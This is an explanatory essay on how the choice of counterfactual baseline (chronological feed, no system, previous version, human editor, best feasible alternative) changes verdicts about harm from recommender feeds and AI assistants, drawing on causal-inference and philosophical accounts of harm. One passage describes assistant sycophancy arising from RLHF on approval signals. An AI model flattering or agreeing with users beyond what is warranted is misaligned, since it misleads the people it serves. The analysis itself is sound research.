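# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when attributing harm to an optimizing AI system

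## What a counterfactual baseline is and why the verdict depends on it

A counterfactual baseline is the alternative situation with which people compare an actual outcome when they say that something caused it. Medical researchers have long used such baselines, because a claim that a drug works has to specify whether it works better than a placebo, an older drug or no treatment. Claims about software that chooses what people see or answers their questions now need a baseline too. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their services create, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the law names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. Saying that a recommender created a risk means that the risk would have been smaller under some alternative, and the choice of alternative can change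 the size of the difference and even its direction.

Suppose a person watches videos on a platform whose recommender proposes what to play next, and 10 of every 100 videos she watches are harmful by some agreed label. On a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts she follows, newest first, 8 of every 100 would be harmful. If she had neither and searched for videos herself, 12 would be. The recommender therefore adds 2 harmful videos per 100 relative to the chronological feed and removes 2 relative to unaided search. Both figures are correct. A critic who cites the first and a company that cites the second may agree on what she watched and what she would have watched under each alternative, but disagree about which alternative to use as the baseline.

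Epidemiologists have faced the same problem. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, argues that "the effect of smoking a pack a day" is meaningless without at least an implied reference action. A pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, makes the same point with drug trials. Comparing a pill with a placebo estimates a different effect from comparing it with an established drug, and researchers should know which effect they want to estimate before they begin.

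### Systems that optimize, and what they learn from users

An optimizing system is one whose builders choose a measurable quantity, called the objective, and use automated methods to push the system's output toward higher values of it.

Most large social media feeds use engagement-based ranking, in which a model predicts how likely the user is to click, reply to, share or linger on each candidate post, and the software ranks the posts by those predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why platforms settled on engagement. Companies care about revenue and returning users, but they have no good way to measure how showing a particular post affects either. They can, however, immediately record what the user did with each post.

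X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code to show the arithmetic. As Li and Gao (2026) set out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, each post receives a score

S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will react in way k and wₖ is the weight that the platform gives to that reaction. In the 2023 release a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Take two posts. The model gives post A a 1% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, so on these three reactions it scores 0.135 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.195. Post B has chances of 0.2%, 3% and 25%, and scores 0.182. Post A ranks higher. X published new weights in August 2026, in which a reply counts for only 5.0. With the other two weights held where they were, A falls to 0.11 and B to 0.165, and the order reverses, although nothing about the user has changed. Li and Gao describe the predictions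 as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgment made by the platform, which is roughly where the line between user and objective runs.

Outsiders can seldom draw that line exactly. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

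AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn from approval instead of clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating a model's responses to a prompt with a set of reward signals, then updating the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them; one update in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. Many of these signals start from human comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant toward answers with high predicted reward. If those people favour agreement, the reward model learns that preference and optimization can amplify it.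 *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that people do favour agreement, from an analysis of existing comparison data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win. The resulting tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users more than is warranted is called sycophancy.

Both systems use data on human behaviour, and their output reflects both the objective and user demand, meaning what users would seek or believe without the system's influence. A feed that shows angry political posts to someone who likes them is partly serving her and may also be pushing her further than she would have gone. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that the YouTube algorithm and "users' natural behavior" produce rabbit holes together, and it criticizes the habit of blaming only one of them. Earlier rankings also create some of users' current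 demand, because people follow accounts that the feed has shown them.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how much demand can matter. It gave 600 simulated users a "similar people also watched" recommender and a catalogue of 600 items on five political topics. When users started with one far-right item and then picked at random from their recommendations, the far-right share of those recommendations rose from roughly 13% to 17% in twenty steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they never consumed extreme topics more than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. The recommender's code was the same in both runs. The model is deliberately simple and is offered only as proof that such a pattern is possible.

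In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts replay 60 videos from a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube received the same signals from each. One account then continued with the videos the person had watched next, while the others followed mechanical rules, such as always taking the top sidebar suggestion. The accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing, especially for heavy consumers of far-right content. The gap depended on the rule. The regression intercept, which estimates the difference in partisan score, was 0.047 for random homepage picks, 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.016 for random sidebar picks.

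The experiment found that relying exclusively on recommendations moderates viewing relative to what people browsing ordinary YouTube went on to watch. Those people also had recommendations on the screen, so their viewing does not reflect demand alone. The experiment did not test whether the recommender moderates viewing relative to a chronological feed.

### Potential outcomes, random assignment and the size of an effect

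A counterfactual is a "what-if" statement about how things would have gone under circumstances that did not occur. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* has a homely example: "bringing an umbrella prevented me from getting wet" means that without the umbrella I would have got wet, or at least would have been more likely to. To make such statements precise, Greenland asks for a subject (a person or a population), a list of two or more actions that could have been taken, and an outcome measured afterwards. Each action on the list has a potential outcome, the value that the outcome would take if that action occurred. Write Y(r) for the number of harmful videos per 100 under the recommender, Y(c) for the number under the chronological feed and Y(s) for the number under unaided search. A causal effect is a difference between two of these:

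Y(r) − Y(c) = 10 − 8 = +2

Y(r) − Y(s) = 10 − 12 = −2

The observed 10 is equally 8 + 2 and 12 − 2, because any observed value is the sum of a baseline and an effect. No one can therefore determine either effect from the observed value alone, and there is no third quantity, "the effect of the recommender", behind the two.

The alternative also has to be definite. "Without the algorithm" might mean showing the newest items first, the most popular first, items in random order, or no app at all. Even random order is not neutral. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measures amplification, the extra reach a system gives content relative to a stated baseline. It studies items that carry content warnings and uses each user's own history as the baseline. In one of its datasets, random selection amplified these items the most and a personalized recommender amplified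 them the least. Epidemiologists have argued over how definite an alternative must be. Hernán and Taubman, quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, hold that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined, because exercise and liposuction may lower weight equally but change mortality differently. Their critics reply that obesity could then no longer count as a cause at all. That is a serious objection, but it has little force for ranking rules, because engineers can replace one rule with another, and whoever makes the claim can be expected to name the replacement.

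A person cannot use two systems at the same moment, so at least one potential outcome is always unobserved, and researchers must estimate it from other people or other times. These estimates can be confounded, meaning that the groups being compared would differ even without the system. Suppose recommender users see 10 harmful videos per 100 but would have seen 8 on the chronological feed, so the recommender adds 2. If people who chose the chronological feed see 6, comparing the two groups gives an effect of 4. The extra 2 comes from differences between people who opt out of recommendations and people who don't.

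Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which system. The groups are then alike on average in taste, age, politics and everything else, measured or not, so each group's outcomes can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other group under the same system. Höfler calls such groups exchangeable. He also requires that one person's treatment not affect another person's outcome, which is hard to ensure on social platforms. A randomized experiment estimates an average effect. An average of +2 could mean +2 for everyone, or +12 for one user in five and −0.5 for the rest.

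Researchers often report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it puts outcomes with different scales, such as anger and partisanship, into a common unit. An effect of 2 harmful videos per 100 is 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation between people is 4, but 0.2 if it is 10. Höfler objects to standardized differences as measures of causal effect because they mix the change with the variability of the outcome, so it makes sense to ask for the raw number as well.

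### Exposure, effect on the person, and harm

The example so far concerns only what appeared on a screen. Whether a system changed someone's exposure, whether it changed the person, and whether that change was a harm are three separate questions, but in public argument people regularly treat an answer to the first as an answer to the last. The phrase "harmful video" encourages this mistake because it labels the content but can sound like a claim about the video's effect.

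Exposure is the easiest to measure, but its rate can fall while its total rises. Suppose the recommender keeps our viewer watching 100 videos a week, when she would have found and watched only 50 through search. Compared with search, her rate of harmful videos falls from 12 per 100 to 10, but her weekly total rises from 6 to 10. This worry is realistic. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Twitter's internal experiments, engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the platform compared with the chronological feed.

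Milli and colleagues measured separately what the ranking showed people and how they reacted to it. In February 2023 they collected, for 806 Twitter users, the first ten posts from the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent from followed accounts, and had each user judge both sets. The ranked posts expressed more hostility toward the opposing political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt worse about that side after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. The study recorded the readers' reactions post by post, and they may not last. The paper contrasts them with an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that looked for changes in general political hostility between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, and found no significant effect.

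Whether any of this was a harm depends on the standard used to judge it, which measurements alone can't determine. Judged by users' stated wishes, the ranked timeline did slightly better than the chronological one over all posts (0.06 standard deviations) but worse for political posts (0.18). Someone who thinks citizens ought to see angry politics in an angry time might count neither result as harm, while someone who cares about civic peace might count the hostility as harm even if every user had asked for it. Formal definitions of harm add another comparison, with a default action that the system or its owner could have taken. The question also remains open when a system is found not to increase exposure to problematic content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations moderate viewing, but they say that problematic content may still hurt those who watch it and that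 platforms may still be responsible for limiting the damage.

To attribute harm, the analyst therefore first states what the system did and then chooses the condition to compare it with. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* also recommends this order for defining the effects of interventions. The analyst next specifies the outcome to measure, in which people and over what period, and only then estimates the effect, by experiment if possible. The judgment of harm comes last, and whoever makes it should choose the baseline before seeing which one gives the more convenient answer.

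## Stating the harm claim as a causal comparison

People who say that a feed harmed someone usually mean that she would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states it formally as the claim that an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The closest possible world is the one where the event is absent and as little else as possible is different.

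A feed shows a woman a video of a real killing at nine in the morning, and she is distressed for the rest of the day. If the feed had left the video out, she would have seen it on another site at six that evening and felt just as bad. On the comparative account, the feed seems to have done her little or no harm, because she would have ended the day in the same state. Many people would still say that it harmed her. The formal definitions of harm give different answers in this case. Such cases must be common online, where popular material appears on many sites on the same day.

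### Harm relative to a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the comparative account into a formula. The formula relies on a structural causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms stand for whatever the model leaves out, such as a patient's genes. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other value, including the values under actions that nobody took. An analyst can therefore infer the likely noise values from what happened, change the action and run the same functions again.

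The model contains a context x, the agent's action a, an outcome y and the user's utility U(a, x, y), a number for how good the result is for her. The analyst also has to name a default action, written ā, with which to compare a. If Y(ā) is the outcome that the default would have produced, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y* of the default. For each of these, the formula takes how much better off the user would have been, or zero if she would have been no better off, and weights it by how probable that outcome is given what actually happened. The benefit b is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over the outcomes that an action can produce gives its expected harm and benefit in advance, and the two are related by a theorem:

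E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

The gap in utility between the actual and the default outcome is a benefit if it is positive and a harm if it is negative. Benefit minus harm therefore always equals the gap, and this remains true after averaging.

The left-hand side is the average effect, which is what a randomized experiment estimates. It determines the difference between benefit and harm but not the size of either. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, who fare as if untreated. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The default is no treatment. If a patient's chance of dying from treatment 2 has nothing to do with whether he would have recovered unaided, 100 patients divide like this:

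| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| would live | lives | 50 | 40 |
| would die | lives (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| would live | dies (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| would die | dies | 20 | 10 |

Under either treatment, 80 patients live, 30 more than would live untreated. Treatment 1 saves 30 patients who would have died and kills none, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived.

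A trial could not have told the two treatments apart. It would show about 80% survival with treatment and 50% without for each, and those figures are compatible with harm to anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100. The 0 and the 10 in the table come from knowing how the treatments work. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) explains that a trial can only bound this kind of harm, because it never reveals both outcomes for the same patient. Feed experiments have the same limitation.

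Richens and colleagues want automated systems to maximize U − λh instead of U alone, where U is utility, h is harm, and λ sets how heavily harm counts. In one example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can multiply her stake by up to twenty, cancel the investment, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. If it maximizes expected return, it multiplies the stake by twenty, and a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. If it penalizes variance, it never makes the $10 trade, because the penalty falls equally on losses from market swings and losses from its own trades. If it penalizes harm relative to leaving the investment alone, and λ is high enough, it makes the trade. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, which they take from a meta-analysis of trials, a dose slightly below the most effective one cuts expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

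They also prove a result about objectives that depend only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, the environment can change so that maximizing the objective causes needless harm, meaning that another action would serve the user at least as well and harm her less. Predicted engagement and user approval are both such objectives. The theorem establishes only that such an environment exists, so someone who claims that a particular feed causes needless harm still has to show that the feed is operating in one.

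Some statisticians reject the whole approach. On what Sawant and Stensrud call the interventionist definition, a treatment is harmful if it lowers average utility, which an experiment can measure directly. By that definition, treatments 1 and 2 are equally good. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that counterfactual and interventionist analyses always agree about harm when both use the same information. The treatment example makes this plausible. If doctors could identify in advance the 20% whom treatment 2 kills, they could say that it lowers average survival in that group from 50% to zero, without reasoning about what would have happened to a particular patient. For feeds, this is a reason to report effects on vulnerable groups separately, but that is possible only when someone knows how to identify those groups.

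### Pre-emption, omission and the default utility

The comparative account has two old problems, pre-emption and omission. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) illustrates both with Batman. In the first example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him if he had still been alive. Because he would have died either way, the comparative account wrongly implies that the heart attack did him no harm. In the second, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account wrongly implies that Batman harmed him.

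Beckers and colleagues deal with pre-emption by using a definition of actual causation, meaning what it is for one particular event to cause another. An event, rather than some alternative to it, caused an outcome, rather than a different outcome, under three conditions:

- **AC1.** The event and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2.** Replacing the event with the alternative produces the different outcome, if one may hold some other facts as they actually were.
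- **AC3.** The event contains no superfluous part.

AC2, the main condition, tests whether the outcome changes when we remove the candidate cause while holding certain actual facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The ordinary "would it have happened anyway" test, which lawyers call but-for causation, is the special case in which we hold nothing fixed.

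Judging whether an omission is harmful requires a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms a person if it leaves her below that level (H1) and the event, rather than an alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one (H2). If Batman keeps golf clubs he could have given to Robin, who has no claim to them, Robin's default is the utility of not having clubs. H1 is not met, so Batman has merely failed to benefit him. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought his caddy Robin a new set every season, the default would be the utility of having clubs, and keeping them would harm Robin. Similarly, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he relies on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

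A third condition, H3, separates harm from strict harm. Harm is strict only if the alternative action, with nothing held fixed, would have led to an outcome no worse than the actual one. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and has no time to hand control to its driver, Bob. It swerves into a fence and injures him, but carrying on would have injured him more severely. If the default is an uninjured Bob, the car harmed him but not strictly, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered clear. If he is right about his driving, adding "alert the driver" to the list of possible actions makes the harm strict, so the verdict depends on that list as well as on the default.

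Beckers and colleagues object that the default itself can never be harmful under the formula with a default action. For example, a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the prescription with itself and returns zero harm, although the doctor has harmed the patient.

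A defender of the formula can answer by choosing the default to fit the question. Richens and colleagues compare a medicine with a placebo when the question is what the medicine did, and a medical decision with standard clinical policy when the question is negligence. The allergic patient was harmed relative to the placebo but not relative to standard policy, and both answers are reasonable. The golf clubs can be treated the same way. If a friend owes nobody a present, the default is to keep the clubs, so keeping them does no harm, but if a shop clerk's customer has already paid, the default is to hand them over. This works, but whoever makes the claim must say whether the complaint concerns the effect of an action or a failure of duty. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) draws the same distinction, arguing that if "do no harm" means upholding the due standard of care,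 it cannot simply be equated with avoiding counterfactual harm.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues calculate 0% and 10%. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare all three options at once and set the default utility to that of a cured patient. On their account, treatment 2 causes the death of everyone who dies after taking it, which is 20% of patients. Treatment 1 is also followed by death in 20% of patients, but only four in five of them would have lived on treatment 2, so it harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. They criticize the no-treatment default because it implies that a hospital that treats nobody does no harm.

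That criticism is weaker if the hospital also counts benefits, as in U − λh. Leaving patients untreated then scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so leaving them untreated scores higher only when λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 in their drug example, so the problem remains at those levels of harm aversion.

Actual causation can also imply harm where there seems to be none. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had attempted a rescue. AC2 lets us hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The officer's decision therefore counts as a cause of the death and, on the natural default, as a harm, although nothing he could have done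 would have saved the soldier.

### A baseline in the person's own past

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, also requires causation but uses the person's earlier state as the baseline. An event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. Batman's keeping the clubs does not harm Robin, because Robin is no worse off than he was before. The heart attack harms Batman as long as it caused his death, because he was alive before it. Zhou relies on common-sense judgments about causation and assumes that simple counterfactual theories of it are false.

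This approach has few supporters. In *What it means to suffer harm*, Zhou defends a closely related view while calling it "the most unpopular account", and answers critics who doubt that a worsening is sufficient or necessary for harm. Whether it is necessary matters for feeds. If a teenager with an eating disorder would have recovered without a feed's stream of dieting videos, she may be no worse off than before. The historical baseline then implies no harm, while the comparative account implies serious harm. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, would count her as suffering harm because she is badly off, whether or not she is also worse off. But her condition then counts as a harm whatever the feed did, so its cause has to be established separately.

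A historical baseline also needs a date. The date is obvious for a single video, but for a feed that someone has used for ten years, "before" could mean last week or the day she opened the account. Her age, friends and work will also have changed over those ten years, so a comparison with her past can't by itself show that the feed caused the harm.

### The video that she would have found anyway

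For the woman who saw the video at nine, the natural default action is to show the same feed without it. Let her utility be 1 if she is well at midnight and 0 if she is distressed. If she was certain to find the video elsewhere, her utility under the default is also 0, so the harm in the formula of Richens and colleagues is zero. If she had a 70% chance of finding it, the harm is 0.3. With only two possible outcomes, this number is the probability of necessity, the chance that harm that followed an exposure would not have happened without it.

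Describing the outcome in more detail changes the answer. She had fifteen hours of distress before midnight because of the feed and would have had six because of the other site, so the feed caused nine more hours of distress even if the evening exposure was certain. A platform that says "it would have happened anyway" should have to show that the harm would have been as severe and lasted as long.

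The feed harmed her under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, even when only her state at midnight counts. She never saw the video on the other site, because she had already seen it that morning. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the video from the feed, she is well at midnight, so the feed caused her distress. If her default is an undisturbed day, H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because leaving the video out would not have made her day worse. If the other site had shown a longer and more graphic version that would have upset her more, the harm would no longer be strict. The platform's best defence is to dispute the default, for instance by arguing that she looks for such videos every evening and is seldom undisturbed.

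Richens and colleagues can reach a similar verdict with a path-specific version of their formula, which counts the feed's direct effect on her but not the evening exposure it spared her. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has given a rule for choosing which paths to count, so a modeller can tailor the result. The objection is fair, but their own freedom to hold facts fixed can also mislead, as the soldier's case shows.

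By the historical baseline the feed harmed her too, since she was well at one minute to nine and it is common sense that the feed upset her. If she was already upset from seeing the same footage the day before and felt no worse after seeing it again, there was no harm. On the interventionist definition, if only her state at midnight counts, there was no harm in either situation, because the average state at midnight across many users like her would be the same with or without the video in the feed.

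The plain test does worse when two sufficient causes act together. If a friend's message with the same video reaches her just as the feed shows it, and either alone would have distressed her just as much, then removing only one would not have helped. By the plain test neither harmed her, yet she would have been fine if both had been absent. If the second source were another platform, each company could truthfully say that its own contribution made no difference, and nobody would be answerable for her distress.

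Actual causation only partly solves this. The message did arrive, so she is still distressed if we hold it fixed and remove the feed's copy, which means the feed alone is not a cause. The two exposures together are a cause, because removing both changes the outcome and removing only one does not. In the terminology of Beckers and colleagues, the feed is part of a cause, and their definition of harm applies to the pair. Holding one platform responsible requires the further premise that contributing part of a sufficient cause is enough. Zhou's account reaches that conclusion more directly if common sense counts each exposure as a cause, but it has no theory of causation to settle cases where intuitions differ.

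### Choosing the default

None of these definitions determines which default is right. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general recipe for choosing one and think a definition should expose disagreement about it. In one of their examples, a medical AI that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with that of a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved him. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. Both sides may accept the same causal model and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed.

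In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), the default is a human expert working without the system, so the system can do harm only where the expert alone would have been right. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares any two actions, one of which does better on average, with no fixed default. Its harm rate is the share of people for whom the action that is better on average turns out worse.

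The philosopher Daniel Immerman proposed a single baseline for every case: what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this fails when an agent performs several actions at once, which is a problem for feeds because they fill many slots on a screen together. Alastair Norcross goes further, rejecting statements of the form "this act harmed her" and holding that one can say only that an act was worse for her than one alternative and better than another. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends statements that an act harmed someone against Norcross's view. An analyst can use Norcross's more informative wording without taking sides, for example by saying that the feed was worse for her than a chronological one and better than unaided search.

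With three or more alternatives, even pairwise verdicts can mislead. Sawant and Stensrud constructed an example with tuberculosis patients, whose outcomes they rank from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one patient in six, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five patients in six, 6 for the rest |

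At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no antibiotics than on weak ones. A platform could similarly change its ranking twice, check each time that no more than half of its users were worse off than under the previous version, and still end up with a feed that leaves most of them worse off than the original did.

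Comparing average utilities can't produce such a circle. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options in the example average 3.5. But Sawant and Stensrud show that other utilities that keep death at the bottom and a full cure at the top can put the three options in any order.

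## Which alternative to compare the system with

So far we have compared the woman's recommender, which showed her 10 harmful videos per 100, with a chronological feed that would have shown her 8 and unaided search that would have shown her 12. People who argue about feeds and assistants use at least six kinds of baseline. The table gives an invented figure for her under each.

| Baseline | What stays fixed | Question it answers | Who has reason to choose it | Harmful videos per 100 |
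|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | her wants and everything else she could turn to | Is she better off without it? | a user thinking of quitting, a campaigner for a ban | 12 |
| Chronological or random order | the platform and its posts; for chronological order, also the accounts she follows | What does the ranking add? | researchers, legislators | 8 |
| Previous version | everything except the latest change | Did the update make things worse? | engineers deciding on a release | 11 |
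| Same system, different objective | the catalogue, the data and the interface | Does the harm come from what the system maximizes? | designers, critics of engagement-based ranking | 7 |
| A human doing the same job | the task and the person served | Has automation made the service worse? | professional bodies, displaced editors | 3 |
| Best feasible alternative | the technology, money and knowledge available at the time | Was the harm avoidable? | someone seeking compensation | 6 |

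The recommender's effect ranges from −2 (compared with no system) to +7 (compared with a human editor), and each of these baselines can mislead.

### How the baselines mislead

The estimate of harm depends on what the user would do without the system. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends anything harmful. At each step the user either accepts a recommendation or picks something herself from a larger catalogue that includes harmful items. Suppose she accepts 60% of the time, and 5% of her own picks are harmful. Then 2% of all her choices are harmful, compared with 5% if there were no recommender, so the platform appears to reduce harm. But in the full model, each choice also shifts her tastes toward the item chosen. If the recommendations change her tastes so that 15% of her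 own picks become harmful, the overall rate rises to 6%, and the platform has added harm without showing a harmful item. An analyst who assumed that she would have had these same tastes without the platform would put the no-system rate at 15% and credit the platform with preventing most of the harm.

Close substitutes can also hide a system's effect, as when the feed and a friend's message delivered the same video at once. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, therefore replays the recorded episode without each agent in turn, leaving the others free to compensate. It also calculates the effect of removing the whole group. The same check makes sense for video apps, because someone who quits one may open another.

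A company that tests each release against the last one learns whether the update made things worse, but not whether the old version was good. Sawant and Stensrud judge a new treatment against the existing standard of care, which is reasonable if doctors have good evidence for that standard, but a company may have kept its old ranking model only because it raised engagement. Small changes also accumulate. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) imagine a judge who counts an article as amplified if over 10% more people see it than under the baseline. If ten successive updates each raise an article's reach by 8%, no update counts as amplification compared with the previous version, yet the article's reach more than doubles (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16).

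Changing only the objective best matches the complaint that a company is maximizing the wrong thing. Milli and colleagues did this when they re-ranked posts by users' stated preferences. But people adapt to a new objective. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reports that when Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. In some experiments users took three to six months to adjust, so a week-long test shows how the new objective performs on content made for the old one.

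Comparing the system with a human editor seems natural where software has replaced one, but the job has usually changed too. An editor chooses one front page for everybody, while a feed fills a separate page for each of millions of users. The 3 harmful videos per 100 in the table may describe a service that no staff could provide at that scale. The analyst also has to say whether the human is an average editor or an excellent one. Editors aren't neutral either. Stray and colleagues mention in their 2022 article that the BBC acknowledges it unavoidably amplifies ideas by reporting on them.

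The best feasible alternative is the most demanding baseline, because any system short of the best then counts as harmful. Whoever uses it has to say what "best" means and show that the alternative would have worked. For example, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model of exposure and retweeting to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They then looked for ranking settings that would raise engagement, spread users' attention over more accounts and reduce segregation (the division of accounts into clusters with separate audiences). In simulation, they achieved all three by halving two parameters, one controlling how far the ranking concentrates on what the most similar users like and the other how much an account gains from posting often. Retweets rose by 3.8 per user per month.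 A critic could argue that Twitter should have used this design, but only deployment could show whether real users would respond as the model predicts, and a design published in 2026 can't show that Twitter was careless in 2018.

### Whether a chronological feed is neutral

Chronological order is the usual baseline in research on feeds. The audit *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) still measures X's ranked feed against it. It looks neutral because the user picked the accounts, the time of posting sets the order, and nobody has to predict what she will click. One Mastodon user interviewed for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) likes it because nobody has manipulated it, and the Knight Institute's *Exploring Algorithmic Amplification* gives a chronological feed as its example of a "nonalgorithmic" system.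 In the United States, the proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act would have exempted chronological order from liability, along with alphabetical order, random order and ranking by number of views.

Sorting by time favours accounts that post often. If one account posts twenty times a day and another once, a user who follows both and reads everything sees twenty posts from the first for every one from the second. A random draw from the same posts has the same expected ratio. In Pisani and colleagues' model, an account's visibility depends on its number of posts raised to a power. Under a chronological feed the power is 1, so twenty times the posts means twenty times the visibility. On Italian Twitter the fitted power was below 1 throughout. If it were 0.5, the busy account would have about 4.5 times the visibility of the quiet one, other things being equal. Such a ranking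 disadvantages busy accounts compared with a chronological feed, but favours them compared with equal visibility for every account.

Stray and colleagues add that a purely chronological feed has no defence against spam and can contain a higher proportion of borderline content than a more sophisticated ranking. They say a chronological list of every new item on YouTube or Spotify would be essentially useless.

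A more serious objection is that a user follows some accounts only because earlier rankings showed them to her. The Knight Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, by Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich (2023), uses a small simulation to show how this affects the baseline. The simulation has 100 accounts whose interests come from the same distribution. In each round, every account posts a number that represents its current interest, and the software shows each user the posts closest to her own number. A few favoured accounts get a boost b unrelated to relevance. A user has a 5% chance of following each account she is shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich divide the favoured accounts' appearances in the ranked feed by their appearances in a chronological feed.

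When the boost had stayed constant, this ratio showed no amplification, however large the boost was. The favoured accounts had already gained so many followers that the chronological feed favoured them just as much. If the earlier ranking had been fair, the same measurement would have shown about four times as much exposure for the largest boosts. When the boost had been large in the past but was small at the time of measurement, the ratio fell below 1, as if the software were suppressing the accounts it favoured.

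The simulation exaggerates the problem, since real people choose whom to follow partly by taste. But the mechanism is real. Pisani and colleagues cite a field experiment on X in which people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following accounts they had begun to follow under the ranked feed. This mechanism also affects how to interpret results for individual accounts. Milli and colleagues subtracted the number of each account's posts in chronological timelines from the number in engagement-based ones, and Elon Musk's account had the largest gain by a wide margin. If earlier rankings had helped him gain followers, that figure doesn't include their effect.

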